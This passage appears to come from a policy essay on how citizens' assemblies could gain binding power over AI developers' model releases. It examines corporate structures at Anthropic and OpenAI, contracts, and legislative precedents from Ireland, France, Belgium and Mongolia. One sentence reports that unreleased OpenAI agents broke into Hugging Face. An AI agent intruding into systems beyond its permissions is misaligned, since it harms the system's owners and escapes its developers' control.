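### Anthropic's legal purpose and its Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public in November, states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

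The public can't enforce this duty. Anthropic explained in 2023 that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the status lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders of a listed company can sue over the balancing duty if they together hold $2 million of its stock. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, which a campaign group could afford. Winning would be harder. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

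Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought the legal status was not enough. The Trust holds a single special share. At first this share let it elect one of five directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), and it now elects four of seven. According to Anthropic, directors the Trust had appointed became a majority only in April 2026, almost three years after the company announced the arrangement.

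The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they don't represent the public either. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms that they can renew without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The four in office when Anthropic filed its prospectus were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. According to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they objected to a release, they could advise against it or replace directors.

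Even that power has gaps. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant in October, which left three directors on each side and a chief executive who could break ties. Under the 2023 terms, large enough majorities of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share. Lichtenberg (2026) says in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain for 90 days.

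The Trust could still be useful to the public. It must get advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A similar notice requirement for releases could give the trustees time to consult a panel. They could also publicly promise to replace any director who voted to ignore a panel's decision. But they could break that promise, and nobody outside could stop them.

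### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more direct power. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Its safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that has passed the company's own tests. When the directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

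A committee that can stop a release in a day could also delay one while citizens deliberated, and public officials can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the terms. But nothing requires the committee to ask the public, and when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. The terms may not last, either. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change them because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

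Formal power can also fail in practice. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls how pressure from staff and investors reversed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. A citizens' panel that blocked a popular release could face the same pressure with fewer allies inside the company.

### Charters, contracts and evaluators

A company's charter sets out who holds power in it. Anthropic has used its charter to create special shares for its founders, its Trust and its employees, none of which carries a claim on profits. It could create another for the public. The holder could block the release of any model that did not meet a citizens' panel's conditions, and the company could not amend this rule without the holder's consent. Governments have kept similar "golden shares" in companies they privatised. The Trust's own share had this kind of protection before the flotation.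 According to loops, Anthropic could not convert it to ordinary stock unless the Trust agreed.

A panel disbands after it reports, so a permanent body, such as a small foundation with its own lawyers, would have to hold the share and be ready to go to court. The company would have to fund this body several years in advance so that the company couldn't punish an unwelcome decision by cutting the budget.

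The same foundation could sign a contract with the company requiring it to pay if it released a model without the panel's approval. Anthropic already has contracts that tie large sums to measurable events. Zinner reports that the chip maker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones.

The penalty would have to be large. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, a three-month delay would cost about $1.7 billion in sales, and a company might pay a $100 million penalty rather than wait. The contract should also let the foundation ask a court to stop the release, though a judge might refuse if the terms were vague.

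Outside evaluators can discover that a company has broken its promise, which the foundation would need to know before it could sue, but they can't stop the company themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving such evaluators employee-like access. A contract could give the foundation the right to choose the evaluators and read their full findings, including anything the company removes before publication.

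The table compares these instruments. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can repeal it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit status | Shareholders, in court | The board and shareholders | Months or years |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees, by replacing directors | Founders and employees together | Days, if the trustees agree |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors and safety committee; attorneys general | OpenAI and the attorneys general, by changing the terms | A day for the committee, months for a court case |
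| Charter clause with a special share | The foundation holding the share | Nobody, without the foundation's consent | Days or weeks, with a court order |
| Contract | The foundation that signed it | Both parties, or neither until it expires | Days or weeks, with a court order |
| Evaluators' access | Nobody, unless a contract covers it | The company | Immediate, but only to detect a breach |

Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that a company cannot give the public authority over its decisions. A special share combined with a contract would give the public that authority without a new law. But the premise is right about Anthropic and OpenAI as of December 2026. Both have given outsiders some power over the company, but those outsiders do not include a representative group of citizens.

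### A year with a standing panel

Suppose a developer adopts such a charter clause and recruits a standing panel of 60 people by lottery. At the start of each year, the panel meets for six days and sets conditions for releasing models. For example, it might bar the company from releasing a model that can break into well-protected systems until software makers have had 60 days to fix the flaws the model finds. The conditions apply for a year, so the panel can correct its mistakes when it next meets.

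If a test then shows that a model has an ability on the panel's list, a review starts automatically. The calendar below shows how this might work in 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January–February | The panel meets for six days and writes the year's conditions. |
| 1 March | The conditions take effect. |
| 1 June | A test finds that a new model has a listed ability. The company may not release it during the review. |
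| 2 June | The company gives the evaluators its results and its plan for safeguards. |
| 11 June | The evaluators send the panel a report, with replies from the company and its critics. |
| 12–13 and 19–20 June | The panel questions all three and deliberates. |
| 22 June | The panel approves the release, limits it to certain users or holds it for up to eight weeks. |
| 29 June | If the panel has not decided, the default applies. |

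The review takes 21 days and has a week to spare, so it would have fit within the 27 days OpenAI spent on Astra. It is that quick only because the panel, the evaluators and most of the rules are already in place.

A company could try to avoid a review by not running the test or by disputing the result. The contract could therefore require a test before every release, let the evaluators repeat it, and require a review if the result is missing. Staff would then have no reason to put off a test they expected the model to fail.

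### What happens if the panel misses the deadline

The panel might miss its deadline because members disagree, because the evidence is hard to understand, or because somebody stalls. If the model goes on sale anyway, the public faces a risk that nobody has finished assessing. If the company has to keep waiting, it loses sales, and people who would have benefited from the model wait too.

The default also affects how the company behaves before the deadline. Suppose the panel, once it decides, approves the release half the time and holds it for eight weeks the other half. The panel has a 10% chance of missing the deadline if the company cooperates, and a 50% chance if the company is slow to hand over documents. When the company has to wait for a late decision, the wait adds six weeks on average.

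Under a rule of release by default, a company expects to lose 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 weeks after the deadline if it cooperates, but only 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2 weeks if it stalls. If the company must wait for a decision, it expects to lose 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.6 weeks by cooperating and 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 weeks by stalling.

| Default | Expected delay if the company cooperates | Expected delay if it stalls |
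|---|---|---|
| Release | 3.6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Wait | 4.6 weeks | 7 weeks |

If each week of delay costs the company $130 million in sales, as in the Anthropic example, stalling saves it about $210 million under the first default and costs it about $310 million under the second. Facebook's turnout rule was a default of the first kind, because Facebook got its way if users did nothing. It had little to gain from telling them about the vote.

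Making the company wait for a decision would let opponents of the release win by preventing one. If the panel needed 80% support to decide anything, as the assembly in Snohomish County did, 13 of its 60 members could delay a release indefinitely. A simple majority would be safer. The contract could also limit the wait to twelve weeks, after which a second panel would have to choose between the options by majority vote in a single weekend.

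The default should also depend on whether the company can undo the release. If the panel is late, the company could still offer a model to a few hospitals from its own computers, but it could not publish the model's weights.

Another approach is to make delays count against whoever causes them. The deadline would move back for as long as the company owed the evaluators a document, and the hospitals would get access if the evaluators or the panel were late. Someone would have to decide who was responsible, and an arbitrator both sides had chosen in advance could do that in a day or two.

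### Duties to shareholders

Some people think directors who hand such decisions to a panel are giving away something that belongs to shareholders. Ovadya and colleagues trace this objection to the economist Milton Friedman and the idea that companies do the most good by maximising profit. They reply that maximising profit does the most good only if a company pays for the harm it does to others, which usually takes effective government action. Large investors who own shares across the whole economy might also prefer one company to earn less if its product could damage all the others.

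Corporate law leaves a company some room to bind itself to public decisions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by ABC News, says that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation, however, can weigh other interests against the price. Delaware law also lets a charter move some decisions away from the board. A panel's power would therefore be safer in the charter than in a promise from directors, who might later say that their duties required them to break it.

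Investors don't always insist on control. They paid nearly $120 billion for Anthropic shares in November, although the founders can outvote all the ordinary shares combined. The suppliers who bought $26 billion of the stock got no general vote. But investors may accept the founders' control because the founders also want the company to make money. Investors might pay less for shares in a company that strangers could stop from selling its best product. A developer would treat investors most fairly by adopting the clause before selling them shares, which is still possible for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

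### Confidential information

A panel can write its yearly conditions without seeing secrets, since members only need to know what kinds of abilities models might have and what precautions are possible. The triggered review is harder because its members would need to know what a particular model can do, and some of those details could help criminals or competitors.

The evaluators could see everything and give the panel a summary. Three panel members drawn by lot could then read the original records in a secure room and tell the others whether the summary left out anything important. They might not understand every technical detail, but they could notice if a failed test was missing.

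Now that Anthropic is a listed company, panel members would also have information that could move its share price. Anyone who knew on 20 June that the panel was about to hold back a major release could make a lot of money by betting against the stock. Members would have to avoid trading the stock and keep the outcome secret until it was published. Jurors and company staff already follow similar rules, but a leak is more likely with 60 people than with three.

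### Competitors who do not join

A company that binds itself could lose customers to rivals that don't. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will accept other limits on its pace only if the whole industry does. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, also quoted by ABC News, wonders whether more competition, including from less cautious open Chinese models, will lead American developers to rethink some of their safeguards.

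How serious this is depends on how much time the company loses. A four-week review would use up about a third of a three-month lead and could put a developer with a two-week lead behind its rivals. The yearly conditions might delay the company more than the review if they required months of extra safety work.

A company could make its promise conditional on other companies making the same one. For example, four developers could be offered a contract that takes effect only once at least three have signed, so that none would be bound without at least two others. Competition lawyers would have to check that the companies were agreeing on safety conditions and not on how to share the market. To account for developers that refused to join, the contract could let the panel relax a condition once evaluators confirmed that an outsider had released an equally dangerous model. Holding back would prevent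 less harm by then, though releasing a second dangerous model could still make things worse.

The panel should make that judgment, because a company that could suspend its promise in response to a rival would probably find a reason to do so before every major release. Developers that say they would share power if their competitors did would give up almost nothing by signing a conditional contract now. If they refused, it would be hard to believe that competition had been stopping them.

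## How law could give public deliberation force over AI developers

A legislature can bind a developer to a citizens' panel even if the developer refuses to bind itself. Premise 4 therefore also depends on whether the law can connect a public judgment to a decision about AI. Ireland, France, Belgium and Mongolia have each connected deliberation to law-making on other subjects, and their politicians kept very different amounts of control over the outcome.

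Suppose an assembly concludes that no company should release a model able to break into well-protected systems until software makers have had 60 days to fix the flaws the model finds. The table shows four ways a law could deal with that conclusion.

| Legal route | What happens to the 60-day rule | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Voters accept or reject it. | Voters, and politicians if they decide whether to hold the vote |
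| Duty to answer | The legislature must debate it and either adopt it or explain why not. | A majority of the legislature |
| Required step | Officials may not pass a law or license a model until an assembly has considered the matter. | Officials, who can listen and then decide otherwise |
| Delegated limit | A regulator must apply the 60 days to every release. | The legislature, by changing the statute |

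### Ireland's referendum on abortion

In 1983, Irish voters added an amendment to their constitution that recognised an equal right to life for the unborn and the mother, which ruled out most abortions. Only another referendum could remove it. In July 2016, parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair (Harris, 2018, *Bridging representative and direct democracy?*). A polling company recruited the citizens to match the population by sex, age, region and social class. According to the Council of Europe, the assembly spent five weekends on abortion between October 2016 and April 2017, and recommended a new clause allowing parliament to legislate on abortion.

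The assembly was only advisory. A parliamentary committee reviewed its report and agreed in December 2017 that the amendment should be repealed and not replaced. Three members who opposed abortion refused to sign. The government's bill instead followed the assembly's version, and voters approved it on 25 May 2018 by 66.4% to 33.6%. The new abortion law took effect on 1 January 2019.

The process took 22 months from parliament's resolution to the vote, and more than seven months longer to change what doctors could do. Politicians could have stopped it at several points. They also faced pressure from a growing campaign and from international human rights bodies, so the assembly was not solely responsible for the change.

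Voters sometimes reject what a deliberative body proposes. An earlier Irish convention, made up of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, led to two referendums in May 2015. Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* (2026) reports that voters accepted same-sex marriage with 62% in favour. On the same day, they rejected a lower minimum age for presidents.

The United States has no procedure for a national referendum on AI, but California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, lets voters pass state laws directly. Campaigners could collect signatures to put an assembly's proposal on the ballot without the legislature's help. These votes normally take place every other November, so a proposal finished in early 2027 would have to wait until November 2028. The legislature also usually can't amend a law that voters have passed unless that law allows it. Unless the campaigners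 included a way to update the 60 days, the figure could stay in force long after it had stopped making sense.

### France's promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

After the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron's government asked 150 citizens chosen by lottery how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations, though he kept the right to refuse three.

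Members of France's citizens' climate convention met for seven three-day weekends over nine months, and dozens of experts helped them draft, according to IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France*. They presented 149 proposals in June 2020, and President Macron accepted all but three. By December he was complaining that some members had gone too far, and that a text did not become "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had written it. DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021) reports that the climate bill published in early 2021 contained about 40% of the proposals. The bill became law in August 2021. Macron had also offered a referendum on putting climate protection into the constitution, but it never took place because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

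Researchers disagree about how far the French government fell short of adopting the proposals of the Citizens' Convention for the Climate. Carbone 4, a consultancy, counted 18 proposals that the government adopted as written, 105 that it adopted in part and 26 that it left out. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in a modified form. They consider this a larger effect than people generally assume.

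The verdict depends mostly on how much credit to give a proposal that was adopted in modified form. Members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, and the law did so only where it takes less than two and a half. A weaker flight ban still removes some flights, but a weaker safety limit may achieve much less. If software makers need 60 days to fix flaws in their products, a 10-day rule would leave most of those flaws unfixed when the model came out.

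Macron's promise was political, so no court could enforce it. President Moon's promise about the Shin-Kori reactors was no more legally binding, yet he kept it. But Moon had asked one question with two possible answers, while Macron received 149 proposals and could drop dozens without openly rejecting them all. Giraudet (2022) calls for firmer commitments about what happens after an assembly reports. The assembly can help by making its recommendations detailed, since Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government responded more to those. An assembly on AI would probably have more influence if it proposed a few precise rules instead of many general ideas.

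### East Belgium's permanent citizens' council

The German-speaking region of Belgium has its own parliament, with powers over matters such as schools and health. On 25 February 2019, it passed a decree that made deliberation a permanent part of its work. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, all former assembly members, chooses topics, convenes a new assembly for each one and checks what happens to the results.

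The decree requires a parliamentary committee, working with the relevant ministers, to state whether and how it will carry out each recommendation. The committee must explain each refusal separately and then discuss its answer in public with the assembly's members, according to GrenzEcho's *Wenn ostbelgische Bürger Politik machen* (2019). Parliament must also hold two debates within a year of the report, as Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains, but it does not have to accept the recommendations.

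Politicians chose a milder version of the system than the experts who helped design it had proposed. According to Vivant Ostbelgien (2019), a party in the regional parliament, the experts' proposal would have given special status to any recommendation with 80% support in the assembly. Members would have worked with parliament's lawyers to turn it into a decree, and parliament's presiding body would have voted on it.

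Even so, the region has changed some of its policies. In 2022, one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The region also made it easier to qualify for low-income housing.

Much of this may be because the council outlives each assembly and can keep pressing for that assembly's recommendations. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that council members in East Belgium regularly meet ministers and sit in on committee meetings, which is more than the decree requires. They have also learned to explain the purpose of each recommendation, because parliament found that many early ones were too vague or called for policies that already existed. In return, parliament has gained some control and now proposes at least one of the topics the council selects.

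The answers come slowly, however. The sixth assembly, on how schools can teach emotional skills, filed its recommendations on 19 November 2024. Parliament adopted the final report 16 months later, on 30 March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II*. Anthropic would release about seven flagship models in that time at its usual pace of one every ten weeks. A similar duty for AI would need a deadline of a few weeks and a rule for what happens if the legislature misses it. For example, the 60-day rule could take effect automatically unless legislators voted it down in time.

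### Mongolia's compulsory poll

In Mongolia, a law of 9 February 2017 and a change to the rules for amending the constitution require parliament to hold a deliberative poll before it amends certain parts of the constitution. In April that year, 669 people met in the capital for two days of deliberation. They rejected two proposals that had support among the main parties: adding a second chamber of parliament and ending direct presidential elections. Parliament included neither in the amendments it passed in November 2019.

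The second poll moved faster. Parliament ordered it on 22 December 2022, 795 people deliberated on 14 and 15 February 2023, and parliament amended the constitution on 31 May. The process took just over five months, far less than in Ireland, partly because no referendum followed. The amendment enlarged parliament from 76 to 126 members and introduced some proportional representation. *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 82% of participants with an opinion supported a larger parliament and 71% supported a mixed electoral system.

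The Mongolian law professor Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu is less impressed. Odonkhuu writes in *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* that most participants opposed frequent changes to the constitution, and that officials emphasised the answers that favoured an amendment. Participants had supported improving parliament's capacity to represent citizens, which could also have meant electing more women or reducing the influence of money.

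The 2017 poll had worse faults. *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform* (Odonkhuu, 2017) reports that the ruling party, which held 65 of the 76 seats in parliament, chose all the themes and appointed every member of the council that supervised the poll. Participants received their briefing booklet only on the day of the poll. The booklet had five pages on one proposed state body, described as the best model, and a page or two on each of the other subjects.

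Parliament can also change the procedure. On 24 August 2022, it amended the law on how to amend the constitution, and it amended the constitution the next day. Odonkhuu mentions no deliberative poll on that change.

Making deliberation a required step in AI licensing would fix the timing problem as well as the problem of authority. If a regulator could not license a model until an assembly had reported, the developer would have to wait, so the decision window could never be shorter than the process time. American environmental law similarly requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it, and a court can halt the project if they skip the study. But once they have done the study properly, they may still choose the more harmful option. An AI regulator could likewise consider an assembly's report and still license the model against its advice.

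### A limit that a regulator must apply

Under the strongest of the four routes, legislators would pass a statute and leave part of it for a public body to decide. Monetary policy works like this in Britain, where the government sets an inflation target of 2% and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. In an AI law, an assembly would set the target, such as the 60 days, and a regulator would apply it to each model.

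Cambridge, Massachusetts, came fairly close to making public deliberation legally binding in 1977, when it turned conditions for genetic research proposed by a board of residents into an ordinance. The city council still had to vote on them.

Regulators already use limits on risk. British safety officials, for instance, say an industrial plant should expose anyone living nearby to a yearly chance of death of no more than about 1 in 10,000. Officials chose that figure themselves, but local residents could also decide how much danger people should put up with.

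### Where a public judgment could fit into AI law

By late 2026, several laws applied to frontier developers, but none gave an assembly a formal role. Amodei describes the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. The European Union's AI Act goes further, and his June 2026 proposal would go further still in some respects.

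| Law or proposal | What developers must do | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Where an assembly could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Each developer, in its framework | Advising on the state's yearly review of the law's definitions, which starts in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same | Each developer | Advising the new state office that will oversee developers |
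| EU AI Act, with powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | Mostly each developer, under the European Commission's supervision | Advising the Commission on which risks it should refuse to accept |
| Amodei's proposal | Let qualified outsiders test each model above a certain amount of computing power | The government, using the test results | Defining an "unacceptable" risk |

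A company could comply with the California law while accepting a level of risk that most people would find shocking, as long as it published that level and kept to it. An assembly's advice on definitions might bring more models under the law, but it would not make any of them safer to release. To give the 60-day rule force, California's legislature would have to set minimum standards for the frameworks and let an assembly write some of those standards.

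The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Several leading developers have also signed a code of practice that asks each of them to define which risks it considers acceptable. The Commission already convenes panels of about 150 randomly chosen citizens on subjects such as food waste. It could ask such a panel which AI risks are acceptable and use the answer when it assesses each company's definition. This would not require a new statute, but the Commission could ignore the panel's answer.

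Amodei compares his plan to the way the US government certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. He wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A limit set by citizens in advance could be one, because they can't know whose model will reach it first. If officials decide what is unacceptable only after seeing the results, a company with friends in the White House may get an easier verdict than its rivals.

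### Federal resistance

The US government has mostly opposed strong AI regulation. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His June 2026 executive order ruled out turning its voluntary model reviews into a licensing requirement, and he later threatened to prosecute developers that tried to slow down. But in July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

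The same government nevertheless made Anthropic restrict Fable 5 in a single evening. Officials are evidently willing to stop a model when they choose to, but they have resisted a standing rule for when they must stop one. An assembly would need such a rule. A national blocking power would require an act of Congress, either signed by the president or passed over a veto by two-thirds of both chambers.

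### Using government contracts

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has proposed a way to influence developers without regulating them. Under his plan, published in Tech Policy Press, a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three AI constitutions. A company that wanted to sell a model to the federal government would have to train it on one of the three.

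Council members would serve for two years, starting with three months of lessons on AI. They would choose from constitutions submitted by developers, research organisations, universities and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures, rather than write their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency, would test how models trained on each constitution behaved. If AI advanced so far that a chosen constitution no longer worked, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

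Companies could refuse and give up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few would. He also thinks private customers would come to prefer the approved models. Purchasing rules are also easier to introduce than a licensing system, since a government can usually decide what it buys.

However, the plan would give the council no say over whether a company trains or releases a model, because a constitution governs how a model behaves. If members chose three texts that large developers had submitted, those developers would not have to change anything. The plan also relies on federal departments as customers, and they may not want the product, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic showed. Officials who wanted fewer restrictions than a constitution imposed would probably look for ways around it, so Congress would have to bind the departments as well as the companies.

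### British demands for binding assemblies

Pull the Plug, a British group that an Extinction Rebellion co-founder helped set up in late 2025, wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions on how AI should be developed. On 28 February 2026, it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people attended at the peak, and expresses doubt that assemblies will have much influence while Britain lacks even basic AI regulation.

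The coalition asked the government to "back binding Citizens’ Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions" and to support a global pause on frontier research, as MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports. These demands could conflict, because a binding assembly might hear the evidence and decide against a pause, much as the Korean panel decided to finish the reactors. Campaigners who would reject that decision care more about getting a pause than about having an assembly decide.

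A milder proposal came out of a one-day event at the University of Edinburgh, where 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the wider public discussed AI policy. Their report recommends a permanent, properly funded UK citizens' assembly on AI and society, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The assembly would have a continuing role in shaping decisions but would not make them. Whichever version Britain chose, parliament would have to pass a law to make the assembly's decisions binding, and a later parliament could repeal that law.

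### Whether lay people can judge technical risks

People often misjudge risks they have not studied, and critics of public deliberation cite public fears about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. That evidence comes mostly from polls, whereas assembly members spend days questioning experts. But nobody can learn in a few days to evaluate a model that can write new cyberattacks.

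Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, replies that the public should define values and priorities and leave the technical work to experts. Rose has run public engagement programmes at Meta and so has some stake in the idea, but the division is sensible. Engineers would estimate the danger, and members of the public would decide how much is acceptable.

The two jobs are harder to separate when the engineers disagree. Suppose an assembly bars any release with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and three engineers put the chance at 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. The regulator must allow the release if it goes by the majority, but must block it if it uses the average (about 1 in 5,300) or the highest estimate. The assembly therefore also has to choose the rule for settling disagreements. Members can do that without technical knowledge, because the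 choice is about how cautious to be when nobody is sure.

Nobody can yet calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, and a company could hire evaluators who produce low estimates. Under the 60-day rule, a regulator can easily check whether a company has waited. Experts must still determine whether a model can break into well-protected systems, but they can test that more directly than they can estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

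### Whether unelected citizens should decide

Voters can remove a politician who makes a bad decision, but not an assembly that has already disbanded. Advocates can point out that nobody elected the companies' leaders either. This supports more democratic control in general, but it doesn't show why people chosen by lottery should have that control.

Elected politicians would decide how much power the assembly had and could take it back. In Britain, many regulations take effect unless either house of parliament rejects them within 40 days. Parliament could treat the limits an assembly set the same way, so legislators who disagreed would have to vote against them in public. Ireland went further and let every voter decide. A referendum gives a result more authority than an assembly or a parliament can, but it takes much longer.

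In the United States, a judge might find it unconstitutional to give binding authority to a standing panel chosen by lottery. The constitution requires the president, the courts or the heads of departments to appoint the people who exercise lasting federal power, with the Senate's approval for the most senior. Congress could avoid the problem by having the head of an agency decide whether to adopt each limit the panel proposed, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons within two weeks if it refused.

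### Developers in other countries

A national law has some power over foreign companies. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and few large companies would willingly give up a market of about 450 million people. A small country has less leverage. If Switzerland alone adopted the 60-day rule, a developer might launch there two months late, when criminals elsewhere would already have the model.

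Controlling market access also gives a government little power over training abroad or over published weights, which people can download from another country. OpenAI's agents had not been released when they broke into Hugging Face, so a law covering only released models would not have applied to them. California could regulate how developers based there test their models, but not how a laboratory in China does.

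Only an international agreement could cover both, and the Citizens' Track on AI wants the public to have a role in the talks. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the organisation behind the Global Citizens' Assembly. It launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the UN talks in Geneva, and later that month sent recommendations for the next round. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

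If the Citizens' Track succeeds, diplomats will hear what citizens in many countries think, but they will have no duty to act on it unless governments agree to one. The UN cannot order a company to delay a model. For now, the track can strengthen the case for a treaty, which would still need national laws to carry it out.

### How long the law itself would take

A sceptic could still object that a law would come too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on the most capable models until August 2026, more than five years later. California passed SB 53 within a year of its introduction, but only after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. If Amodei is right that extremely powerful AI may be a year or two away, even a law passed fairly quickly could take effect after it arrives.

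Legislators can save time by giving a standing assembly the power to set one narrow number or rule. Suppose a statute takes 24 months to pass, the assembly takes one month to reach a decision, and AI changes enough to require three successive limits. If each limit needs both a new statute and an assembly decision, all three take 3 × (24 + 1) = 75 months. If one statute lets the assembly update the limit, they take 24 + (3 × 1) = 27 months. The first limit arrives in month 25 either way, so delegation speeds up only the later ones.

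The assembly's power has to be narrow for this to work. If it had to reconsider all of AI policy, it could not finish in a month, and its decisions would give courts and companies more to challenge. People who already know the subject can manage narrower questions, such as whether to change a period from 60 days to 90 or add a dangerous ability to a list.

Legislators could also enact the framework now, without knowing the right limit, and leave the assembly to set it. If they convened the assembly while still debating the bill, the first limit could be ready on the day the law took effect, in month 24 instead of month 25. A company could still release a dangerous model in month 10 without breaking any rule, because the law would not yet be in effect.
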